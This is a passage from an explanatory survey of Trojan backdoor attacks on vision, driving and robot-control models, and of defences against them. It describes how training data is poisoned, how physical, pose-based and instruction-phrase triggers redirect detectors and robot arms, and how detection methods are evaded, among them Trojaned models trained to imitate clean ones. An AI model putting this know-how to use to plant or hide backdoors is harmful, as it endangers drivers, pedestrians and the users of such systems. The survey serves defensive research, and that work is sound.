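A company that labels training data for others could carry out the attack by finding images that already meet the conditions and changing their labels, without editing or adding any images. In COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, the researchers found 1,779 such images among 118,287 (1.5%). They either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's label, then trained two detectors with standard settings.

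The detectors were tested on nine phone videos. In six, the umbrella stayed in position while the light changed, the person turned, or the distance varied between 1 and 17 metres. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of position. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack worked, except in the last row, which gives the share in which it was triggered by mistake.

| Frames | YOLOv3, wrong label | YOLOv3, missed | YOLOv8, wrong label | YOLOv8, missed |
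|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella held in position | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Umbrella moving, in position | 98.0% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 95.9% |
| Umbrella moving, out of position | 1.1% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

These rates, measured on video, are high enough for an error to last. But the 17,100 frames, recorded at 60 a second, amount to less than five minutes of footage. Neighbouring frames are almost copies of each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would. The three videos with a moving umbrella show only two people and two umbrellas, always indoors and 5.5 metres from the camera.

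Most errors in the least reliable video came when the umbrella was near the edge of the permitted area. In that video, YOLOv8 mislabelled the person in 11.0% of frames where the umbrella was out of position. An attacker who let the umbrella tilt could therefore lose the effect for several frames in a row.

The figures for false activation don't reflect a larger problem for the attacker, which is that anyone sheltering under an umbrella meets the conditions. On a rainy day the detector would misidentify many pedestrians, and a carmaker that tested it in the rain would probably notice. The usual accuracy test barely reflects these errors. Overall detection accuracy on 5,000 COCO validation images fell by at most 0.9 percentage points, but only about 75 of those images contain the relation if it is as common there as in the training images.

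The researchers also looked inside YOLOv3, which makes predictions on several grids laid over the image. They found the Trojan in the grid of 40 by 40 cells but not in the one of 80 by 80, probably because each cell of the finer grid draws on too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella. *Phantom* also uses interactions between objects as triggers, but it attacks the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes. It can make objects appear, disappear, change label or shift position.

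### Lanes and traffic lights

An attacker can plant a Trojan in a driving system without altering any files. In *Bait and Switch* (2020), the attacker puts up billboards near traffic lights while cars are collecting images to update their model. The labels stay correct, but the model learns to associate the billboards with the state of the lights. The trigger is a physical object both when the attacker plants the Trojan and when they use it, although the experiments took place entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator. The model's accuracy across the simulated city's 37 traffic lights fell from 99.28% to 64% in one test with billboards at 18 of them. In a test where the billboards had moved since the training images were taken, accuracy fell to 84% with three lights affected and 35% with all 37.

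Lane detection affects steering more directly than object detection does. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) used traffic cones as the trigger and poisoned up to 100 training images by changing where the lane lines were marked. The cones rotated the detected lanes by 31 to 39 degrees for four models, and by 18.5 degrees in another result for a model called UltraFast. Each test set had 50 images with the trigger.

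Even the smallest of these angles would matter if it lasted. A car that steered 18.5 degrees off course would move about 3.2 metres sideways over 10 metres of travel, which is most of a lane. At 50 kilometres an hour, that takes 0.7 seconds, or about 22 frames. The model would have to keep making a similar mistake as the car turned and the cones got closer, and a set of still images can't show whether it would.

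Later work with real cones suggests that the effect is less dependable on the road. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) photographed two types of cone at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. The attack succeeded on 57 of 100 images, less often than in simulation. Digitally adding rain, blur or partial covering to the images lowered the rate to 45%, 48% and 49% respectively. With 100 images, differences of a few points between these conditions could easily be chance. The main test of the fluorescent-ink attack by Yuan and colleagues also used still photographs.

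### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model controls a robot directly. It takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and, in many designs, the current positions of the robot's joints. It then outputs a short series of movements. Each movement changes the next camera images, so one early mistake can make the whole task fail.

Many attacks on these models only aim to make the robot fail. Robots also fail without any attack, which inflates the success rates of these attacks. A targeted attack, which has to make the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker, is much less likely to succeed by accident.

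Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, built a targeted attack called BackdoorVLA. Its trigger combines an object in view with a phrase in the instruction. They poisoned 4% of the training demonstrations, replacing the correct movements with those for another task. In LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the object was a popcorn container and the phrase contained the word "magic". They also trained models with only the object or only the phrase as the trigger.

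| Trigger in simulation | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 50.4% | 46.8% | 41.5% | 46.2% |
| Phrase | 86.4% | 58.7% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Object and phrase | 75.4% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 58.4% |

The phrase worked better alone than with the object. The gap between the phrase alone and the object alone was widest in a group of tasks that differ in their goals, where the object succeeded 5.3% of the time on OpenVLA and the phrase succeeded every time. The model probably relies on the instruction to choose between those tasks, so a Trojan can redirect it more easily through the words. Success also depended on task difficulty. With both triggers, it averaged 81.5% in the group with varied objects and 28.1% in LIBERO-10, a more diverse group.

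On a real seven-jointed arm running π0-fast, with a blue cube as the trigger object, BackdoorVLA succeeded 50% of the time. The same setup completed only 60% of its ordinary tasks, so the arm's limited skill may explain many of the attack's failures. TabVLA, an attack that makes the arm open its gripper, had a much larger drop from simulation to the real arm. Its visual trigger succeeded 94% of the time on π0-fast in simulation, but only 20% of the time with a blue cube in front of the real arm.

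BackdoorVLA's phrase also limits who can use the attack, because someone who can put the cube on the table may be unable to change the instruction. An, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *FlowHijack* and use only visual triggers. They also argue that the wording of an instruction has too little effect on these models for a phrase to work well. In their tests, a clean model, π0, did not act on the words "with cup" at the end of an instruction and still moved a bowl when they deleted the word "bowl". Li, Zhao and colleagues tested phrases more directly by training Trojans on them, and found that they worked better as triggers than objects did, though on a different model.

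FlowHijack's triggers are ordinary arrangements of objects, such as an upside-down cup, or things in the background, such as a potted plant. The model it attacks, π0, produces a movement by starting from random numbers $\varepsilon$ and gradually changing them into the planned movement $A$. At stage $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1, the partly formed movement and the direction the network learns to give are:

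$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau A, \qquad v = A - \varepsilon$$

The attacker trains the network to point towards a harmful movement $A^{*}$ when the trigger is present and $\tau$ is at most 0.4. In one version, $A^{*}$ is the correct movement plus a small constant error, so the gripper just misses its object. Another loss term keeps the arm's speed close to normal.

An and colleagues say that the later stages amplify the early error, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Suppose the random starting value is 0, the correct movement is 10 centimetres and the harmful one is 12. At $\tau = 0.4$, the partly formed movement is 4.8 centimetres instead of 4. If the network behaved normally from then on, aiming for 10 centimetres, the error would disappear by the end. The Trojan probably also affects the later stages, since the same network computes them all.

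The table shows how often the robot failed in simulation with each trigger present, using the version with the small constant error. The last column gives the failure rate of a model without a Trojan.

| LIBERO tasks | White pixel patch | Object's state | Background object | No Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 91.1% | 91.1% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Object | 95.5% | 73.1% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| Goal | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 4.2% |
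| LIBERO-10 | 86.7% | 64.4% | 88.9% | 14.8% |

An and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of a trigger look-alike. On the goal tasks, an upside-down cup almost always caused failure, while the same cup upright or on its side did so only about 10% of the time. Moving the cup, halving its size or doubling it made little difference. However, the attacker must control the training loss to plant this Trojan.

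They report that the Trojaned models consistently fail on a real robot arm when the trigger is present, but they give no success rate. In the two cases they describe, the gripper missed an ink bottle when a white bag was in the background, and closed just short of a bowl when the lid was on a cup.

### The robot's starting pose

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the position of the robot's joints at the start of a task as the trigger. Lighting and camera angle don't affect joint readings. The attacker poisons 10% of the demonstrations by changing the starting pose slightly and reversing every movement. A search program looks for a pose that is close to the normal one but different enough for the model to learn. To activate the backdoor, someone has to set the arm to that pose. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, who would have a reason to touch the arm.

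They tested five models in LIBERO and on a low-cost six-jointed arm, with tasks such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. For comparison, they ran two earlier attacks that use visible objects. The table gives the range of failure rates across models and tasks when the trigger is present.

| Attack | Trigger | Simulation, three groups of shorter tasks | Simulation, long tasks | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
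| TrojanRobot | Visible object | 80.4–88.4% | 24.5–85.1% | 35.8–71.2% |
| BadVLA | Visible object | 83.2–89.1% | 46.1–84.3% | 54.4–76.2% |
| State Backdoor | Starting pose | 81.5–90.1% | 43.2–89.0% | 89.5–98.3% |

In simulation, the three attacks worked about equally well on the shorter tasks. On the real arm, the visible objects became much less reliable as triggers, but the starting pose did not. This fits the explanation that changes in light and viewpoint weaken triggers seen by a camera.

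The size of the advantage is less certain. The arm sometimes fails from an unfamiliar starting position even without a Trojan, and the comparison doesn't include an honestly trained model starting from the trigger pose. Guo and colleagues report 100 trials per task, but many of their results, such as 98.3%, aren't possible with 100 pass-or-fail trials. They may have averaged several sets of trials.

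An attacker can set the starting pose by hand without touching any software, just as they could place a sticker or a cup. But the pose reaches the model through joint sensors instead of the camera, so it doesn't fit clearly into either the physical or the digital category.

### A physical trigger that needs access to the software

An attack described as "physical" may require more access than the word suggests. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents three Trojans for robots and describes their visual and joint-position triggers as physical. The visual trigger is a checkerboard noise pattern that software adds to each captured frame, changing pixel values by up to 32 levels. It is therefore a digital trigger by the definition used here, and the attacker needs write access to the camera's output. The pattern is also noticeable, with a PSNR of 19.9 decibels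 and an SSIM of 0.46.

The other trigger starts from Guo and colleagues' idea of slightly altering the arm's starting pose. But the test program gives the model this pose at every step, wherever the arm is. Setting the arm by hand could produce the right reading only at the start, because the joints move as soon as the task begins. To reproduce the tested attack, an attacker would have to falsify the joint readings while the robot runs. As with a door camera, an attacker with that much control might not need a Trojan.

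The first Trojan needs the noise and the pose, the second needs the pose and the word "disrupt" in the instruction, and the third needs all three. The new feature is that replacing "disrupt" with "restore" should turn off the second and third Trojans, even with the other triggers present. The researchers tested the Trojans on recordings of two tasks, sorting cubes and moving a toy brick.

| Trojan | Sorting, full trigger | Brick, full trigger | With "restore" |
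|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and pose | 79% | 43% | Not applicable |
| Pose and word | 67% | 66% | 0% |
| Noise, pose and word | 71% | 63% | 0% |

The off switch worked in these tests. The first Trojan was less selective. On the brick task, part of its trigger activated it 46% of the time, slightly more often than the full trigger did.

These percentages come from 100 separate frames per dataset. A frame counts as a success if the first movement the model predicts is close enough to the attacker's chosen movement, whether or not a robot would fail its task. The model predicts 50 movements at a time, and on the sorting task, about 67% to 76% of them matched the attacker's choice for the two Trojans checked this way. OpenVLA doesn't take joint readings directly, so in a further test with it on LIBERO, the researchers wrote the pose into the text instruction. Success with the full trigger ranged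 from 24.2% to 54.8%.

Syeda and Elmahallawy also show a real robot arm drifting sideways and failing to grasp a piece of rubbish under "disrupt", then working normally under "restore". They scripted both behaviours, and no Trojaned model controlled the arm.

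## Detecting and removing Trojans of each kind

Since tests on ordinary images don't reveal a Trojan, defenders look for traces of it in the model, its training data, or the images the model receives in use. Researchers still compare new defences with a handful of methods from 2018 and 2019. Each of these older methods relies on an assumption about how triggers work that may not hold for a physical trigger such as a pair of sunglasses.

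### Reconstructing a small trigger

A defender who has only the finished model and some correctly labelled images can search for the trigger directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a program that takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to images of everything else. The program changes an image $x$ as follows:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

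Here $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours, and $m$ is a mask that sets how much of the pattern each pixel receives. This is the blending formula of Chen and colleagues, except that the blend ratio can differ from pixel to pixel.

Making a clean face recognition model label every face as Bob takes a large change to the images. If an attacker has trained the model to label anyone wearing a certain sticker as Bob, the smallest change that works can't be larger than the sticker. A detection program can therefore reconstruct one possible trigger for each label and compare their sizes. If one is far smaller than the rest, its label is probably the attacker's target.

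The method assumes that the real trigger is small, that it works on images of every class, and that most labels have no Trojan. A trigger that covers half the face may be no smaller than the change needed to make the model predict a label without a Trojan, so it wouldn't stand out.

Wang and colleagues also use the reconstructed trigger to defend against the Trojan. A defender can block images that activate the same neurons as the trigger, remove those neurons, or retrain the model to ignore the trigger, a method they call unlearning.

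### Looking for poisoned images inside the network

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures train a network on the suspect data, then compare the values that images with the same label produce in one of its later layers.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) assumes that poisoned and genuine images get the same label for different reasons. The model labels a genuine photograph "Bob" because of Bob's face, but it labels a poisoned photograph of Alice "Bob" because of her sunglasses. If the face and the sunglasses activate different neurons, the two kinds of photograph should form separate clusters. The program condenses the values from the last hidden layer into fewer numbers and sorts the images into two groups with k-means, a standard method that puts each point in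 the group with the nearest average. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups even when the data is clean, so a further test is needed to determine whether the split reflects poisoning.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers instead. They give each image $x_i$ a score:

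$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

$R(x_i)$ is the list of values that image $x_i$ produces in a late layer, $\bar{R}$ is the average list for its label, and $v$ is the direction in which the lists vary most. If the poisoned images lie far from the genuine ones, the gap between them accounts for much of the variation, so $v$ runs along the gap and the poisoned images get high scores. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

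Tran and colleagues prove that this separates the two groups if the share of poisoned images under the label, $\varepsilon$, is below one half and the group averages are far enough apart:

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. With 5% poisoned images, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart for the guarantee to hold, and with 25%, about 5. The method can work with smaller gaps, but the proof doesn't cover them.

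In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images among the 5,000 for a label were enough to plant a Trojan that worked about 90% of the time, even when the trigger was a single pixel. The method often removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the trigger produced the target label almost as rarely as it did in a model trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because ordinary images vary too much.

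### Mixing images to see whether the label persists

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines images while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with various others and has the model classify the mixtures. A clean photograph of Alice should produce varied labels, because each mixture contains something different. If a trigger controls the label, most of the mixtures should get the target label.

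The program measures the variety of labels as entropy. If every mixture gets the same label, the entropy is zero, and if ten labels are equally likely, it is about 3.3 bits. An unusually low value suggests a trigger. This assumes that the trigger is still recognisable after blending and overrides whatever else is in the picture. A bright square of strange colours often meets both conditions, but a thin tattoo on a cheek may fade into the other image.

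### Six worn objects

Wenger and colleagues ran the original code for all four methods on their face recognition Trojans, except those triggered by earrings. The Neural Cleanse column gives the share of models in which Neural Cleanse found a Trojan. The other columns give the share of poisoned images each method found.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | STRIP |
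|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% | 39% |

Activation Clustering also flagged 58–74% of the clean images, a higher rate than for the poisoned ones, so picking images at random would have worked at least as well. The researchers set STRIP to allow false alarms on 5% of clean images, so catching 11% of the outline tattoos is only slightly better than chance.

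Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small, which would explain why it missed the bandana in every model and the sunglasses in nine out of ten. But it also missed every tattoo, and the tattoos are small, so size alone can't explain its failures.

Wenger and colleagues argue that physical triggers break the assumption that poisoned and clean images produce different activity inside the model. Sunglasses and bandanas are real objects that the network may already have features for. In support, they report correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between neuron activity on clean images and on images with the objects. They attribute STRIP's failures to its blending, which makes real objects harder to see.

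The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Both sets of photographs show faces, which would make the activity similar with any trigger. The comparison of defences also doesn't include a digital patch in the same small models, so it can't show how much of the failure is due to the triggers being physical objects.

Part of the failure probably has a simpler cause, which is that roughly three quarters of the photographs with the target person's label were poisoned. At a 25% poisoning rate, that label had about 143 poisoned photographs and about 43 genuine ones. The proof for Spectral Signatures requires that less than half be poisoned. Because the genuine photographs were the minority, a method that looks for a small group of outliers could easily pick them instead.

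The same arithmetic explains why Spectral Signatures helped so little. When Wenger and colleagues removed the images it flagged and retrained the models, attack success fell by less than 2%. Removing 43% of the poisoned photographs still leaves about 80, or at least 16% of the training set, which is within the range they had found sufficient for an attack.

This problem also arises with digital triggers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested defences on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images for each of its 100 labels. With Spectral Signatures, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on average at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. At 0.5%, an attacker who changes labels adds about 250 poisoned images to the target label's 500 genuine ones. At 1%, the two groups are the same size, and at the two higher rates the poisoned images far outnumber the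 genuine ones.

Even when only a small share of images are poisoned, they can escape detection if they closely resemble the genuine ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned but did not show the trigger. The defender knew which label to examine and flagged 135 images, but it found no poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, and at best found almost half of the 100. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* describes a clustering method that struggled with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, a kind of trigger that Tran and colleagues had detected by looking for outliers.

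The properties of the trigger objects most likely explain why Neural Cleanse and STRIP failed, since neither defence depends directly on how many images are poisoned. The evidence is still narrow because it comes from ten volunteers and from defences that were only a year or two old.

### Later defences against objects

Newer methods can weaken Trojans that respond to worn objects, but often at a high cost in accuracy. Venkat Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, repair a model by training it further on a small set of clean images, about 5% of the original number. Their method, PGBD, first averages the internal values for each class. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss $L_o$:

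$$L = L_o + \lambda\cos\big(\nabla L_p,\;P_t-P_c\big), \qquad L_p=\lVert f(x)-P_c\rVert^2$$

$P_c$ is the average for the image's own class, $P_t$ is the average for the target, and $f(x)$ is the list of values the image produces. The gradient of $L_p$ points in the direction in which $f(x)$ differs from $P_c$. If that is also the direction of the target, the cosine is high and so is the loss. Training therefore discourages movement towards the target, whatever causes it, so the defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

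The researchers tested PGBD on photographs of celebrities, ten for each trigger. The sunglasses were real and varied from picture to picture, while the tattoos and masks were Snapchat filters. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, with clean accuracy in brackets. Every defence in the table retrains the model in some way.

| Defence | Sunglasses | Tattoo | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
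| None | 86.2% (93.3%) | 72.1% (78.4%) | 99.7% (69.2%) |
| Ordinary further training | 74.5% (98.3%) | 31.9% (92.3%) | 21.1% (73.1%) |
| NAD | 40.4% (70.4%) | 18.5% (84.6%) | 0% (28.1%) |
| I-BAU | 82.9% (90.5%) | 23.6% (82.9%) | 59.0% (72.7%) |
| FT-SAM | 26.0% (89.4%) | 9.2% (92.3%) | 48.2% (75.9%) |
| MCL | 38.1% (33.3%) | 2.4% (40.4%) | 9.6% (21.1%) |
| PGBD | 5.0% (71.7%) | 2.4% (86.5%) | 3.3% (63.5%) |

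PGBD is the only defence that cut the success rate of all three attacks to 5% or less without ruining the model. With the sunglasses trigger, though, the repaired model misclassified more than a quarter of clean photographs, up from one in fifteen. The test was also small. The two accuracy figures are consistent with a set of 60 clean photographs, in which case the model got 13 more wrong after the repair.

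After FT-SAM, the sunglasses trigger still worked about a quarter of the time, but clean accuracy stayed at 89.4%. The researchers rank the methods by averaging the share of accuracy kept and the share of attack success removed, which puts PGBD slightly ahead, 0.86 to 0.83. A company running a door camera might reject both models, because PGBD's misidentifies staff and FT-SAM's lets in about one attacker in four.

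PGBD's basic version also needs the target label, which its designers suggest finding with Neural Cleanse. That could be a problem, since Neural Cleanse missed most of Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses Trojans. Another version treats each label in turn as the target. It cut the sunglasses trigger's success rate to 1.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 63.3%.

Defenses based on reconstructed triggers worked poorly against these objects. MCL, which uses a reconstructed trigger, left a model that classified only about a third of clean photographs correctly and still gave the target label to 38% of photographs with the sunglasses. When A and colleagues based their method on a reconstructed trigger instead of class averages, the masks still worked as triggers 56.7% of the time.

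*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect Trojans but not to remove them. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer, gives data and training instructions to a company, and checks the resulting model. The authority has already trained 14 clean and 14 Trojaned models on the same data. It runs the same images through the company's model and its own clean models, measures how much their outputs differ, and suspects a Trojan if the difference is large.

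These Trojans respond to a whole class of unrelated images, for example by labelling fruit and vegetables as horses. The researchers score detection with

$$J = \text{share of Trojans found} + \text{share of clean models passed} - 1$$

so that guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. K-Arm, a successor to Neural Cleanse that also searches for a small trigger, scored 0.36 on CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training, and about 0 on models with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make models harder to fool. The authority's comparison scored 0.86 on the ordinary models and 1 on the adversarially trained ones.

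Its results were weaker on faces, where the Trojan let one outsider pass as one of the 100 people the model could recognize 96% of the time. The best version of the comparison scored 0.71, equivalent to 24 correct decisions out of 28. Another version, which had done well elsewhere, scored only 0.07. The authority can choose which version to use, but it needs to know in advance which one suits the task.

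A dishonest company can also train its Trojaned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. Berta and colleagues included such models in a test of 25 clean and 25 Trojaned models. The best score was 0.72, achieved with 180 reference models, and K-Arm scored 0. They estimate that preparing the reference models takes about 100 times the resources needed to train one model. The authority also has to know the training data and method, so a buyer who downloads a model from a stranger can't use this approach. The researchers didn't test the approach on Trojans triggered by objects that people wear.

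A defence's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another, even for digital triggers. Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that almost three quarters tested on the simple MNIST or CIFAR-10 images, while only about a fifth used the full ImageNet collection. Only 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. In the team's own experiments, only Metasift stopped attacks on ImageNet while keeping the model useful, but on CIFAR-100 it left models with a clean accuracy of just 9–13%. The team used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have given better results.

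### When the trigger stops working but the Trojan remains

Retraining a model to ignore a reconstructed trigger may leave other ways to activate the Trojan. Suppose an image produces internal values $h$, and the trigger shifts them by $d$. If the last layer multiplies these values by weights $w$ to get the target label's score, the score becomes:

$$w\cdot(h+d)=w\cdot h+w\cdot d$$

A repair can change the earlier layers so that this trigger no longer causes the shift $d$. If the weights $w$ change little, any other pattern that causes a similar shift will still add about $w\cdot d$ to the target's score. The reconstructed trigger may also differ from the attacker's, since Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that works.

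Abad, Franch and colleagues tested this with the alternative triggers they had computed for Trojaned models. They repaired CIFAR-10 models with two methods, NAD and BAN. NAD trains the suspect model to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. BAN disturbs the model's neurons during further training to suppress those that push answers towards the target. The researchers then computed new alternative triggers for the repaired models.

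| Trojan | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A success rate near 10% is about what chance would give with ten classes, so by the usual measure both methods had nearly always removed the Trojan, but the alternatives still worked on most images.

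They also tried unlearning with the alternative triggers by adding them to images, restoring the correct labels and continuing training. Afterwards, for the patch, blended and warping Trojans on CIFAR-10, newly computed alternatives with changes of up to 8 levels still succeeded at least 95% of the time. For the Input-Aware Trojan, new alternatives succeeded less often, 10.4% of the time on one network and 75.7% on another.

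These results show that a low success rate for the original trigger doesn't make a model safe. They don't prove that the remaining weakness is the original Trojan, because the researchers again report no results for models that never had one. The researchers also didn't test physical objects. A defender could test a repaired sunglasses model with other dark glasses and similarly shaped objects, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen.

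### Controls at each entry point

Finding a Trojan is difficult, so a system's owner may also try to keep the trigger from reaching the model or keep poisoned images out of the training set. Researchers have tested only some of these defenses against Trojans.

| Control | Main target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the origin of image files and video feeds | Digital triggers | Proposed |
| Re-encoding, flipping or shrinking images | Digital triggers | Measured |
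| Recording who supplied and labelled training images | Poisoned samples of both kinds | Proposed |
| Testing the model with many different objects | Physical triggers | Proposed |
| Comparing the camera with a second sensor | Physical triggers | Proposed |

A camera can attach a digital signature to each picture, and the receiving system can reject files that have changed since. This would stop an attacker from adding a watermark to a saved photograph, but a photograph of someone wearing the trigger sunglasses would still have a valid signature. Similarly, a signature on a model file shows that nobody has altered the file since its maker signed it, but not that the maker trained the model honestly. Abbasi and colleagues recommend such checks together with inspection of the model's parameters, but do not measure how well they work. They also describe attacks that plant or activate a Trojan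 by changing a single bit of the model in a computer's memory, after any check of the file.

Re-encoding needs no information about where an image came from. Like flipping and shrinking, it can stop an unprepared attacker, but an attacker who expects it can train the Trojan on images altered in the same way. It also offers little protection against triggers that are large objects, such as sunglasses.

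For physical triggers, the owner has a better chance of stopping the attack while collecting the training data. By recording who supplied each image, the owner could limit how much one person can contribute, or remove everything from a contributor who turns out to be dishonest. An insider with a good reputation could still contribute poisoned images, and Wenger and colleagues showed that a few insiders' own photographs can be enough to plant a Trojan.

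Testing with varied objects is simple, but the tester has to guess the right object. If there are 1,000 equally likely triggers and the tester tries 50, the chance of including the right one is 5%. Taking more photographs of each object hardly helps, because a Trojan that works in 90% of photographs of its trigger would show up in at least one of three independent photographs 99.9% of the time. The person wearing the trigger can matter too, since Dao and colleagues designed their Trojans to respond to a single wearer. A Trojan that responds to any red flower would be easier to find than one that requires a particular pair of glasses on a particular face.

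A second sensor could help if the trigger affects only one of the two. A thermal camera barely records the pattern on a coloured sticker, so a separate model that uses thermal images would probably not respond to it. The door could then stay locked whenever the two models disagreed. An attacker who had poisoned both models could still get in with an object that changes the picture from both cameras, as a bandana can. Models without Trojans also disagree sometimes. If each independently made mistakes on 2% of people, they would disagree about nearly 4%, so at a door used by 1,000 people a day, staff would have to check about 40 by hand.
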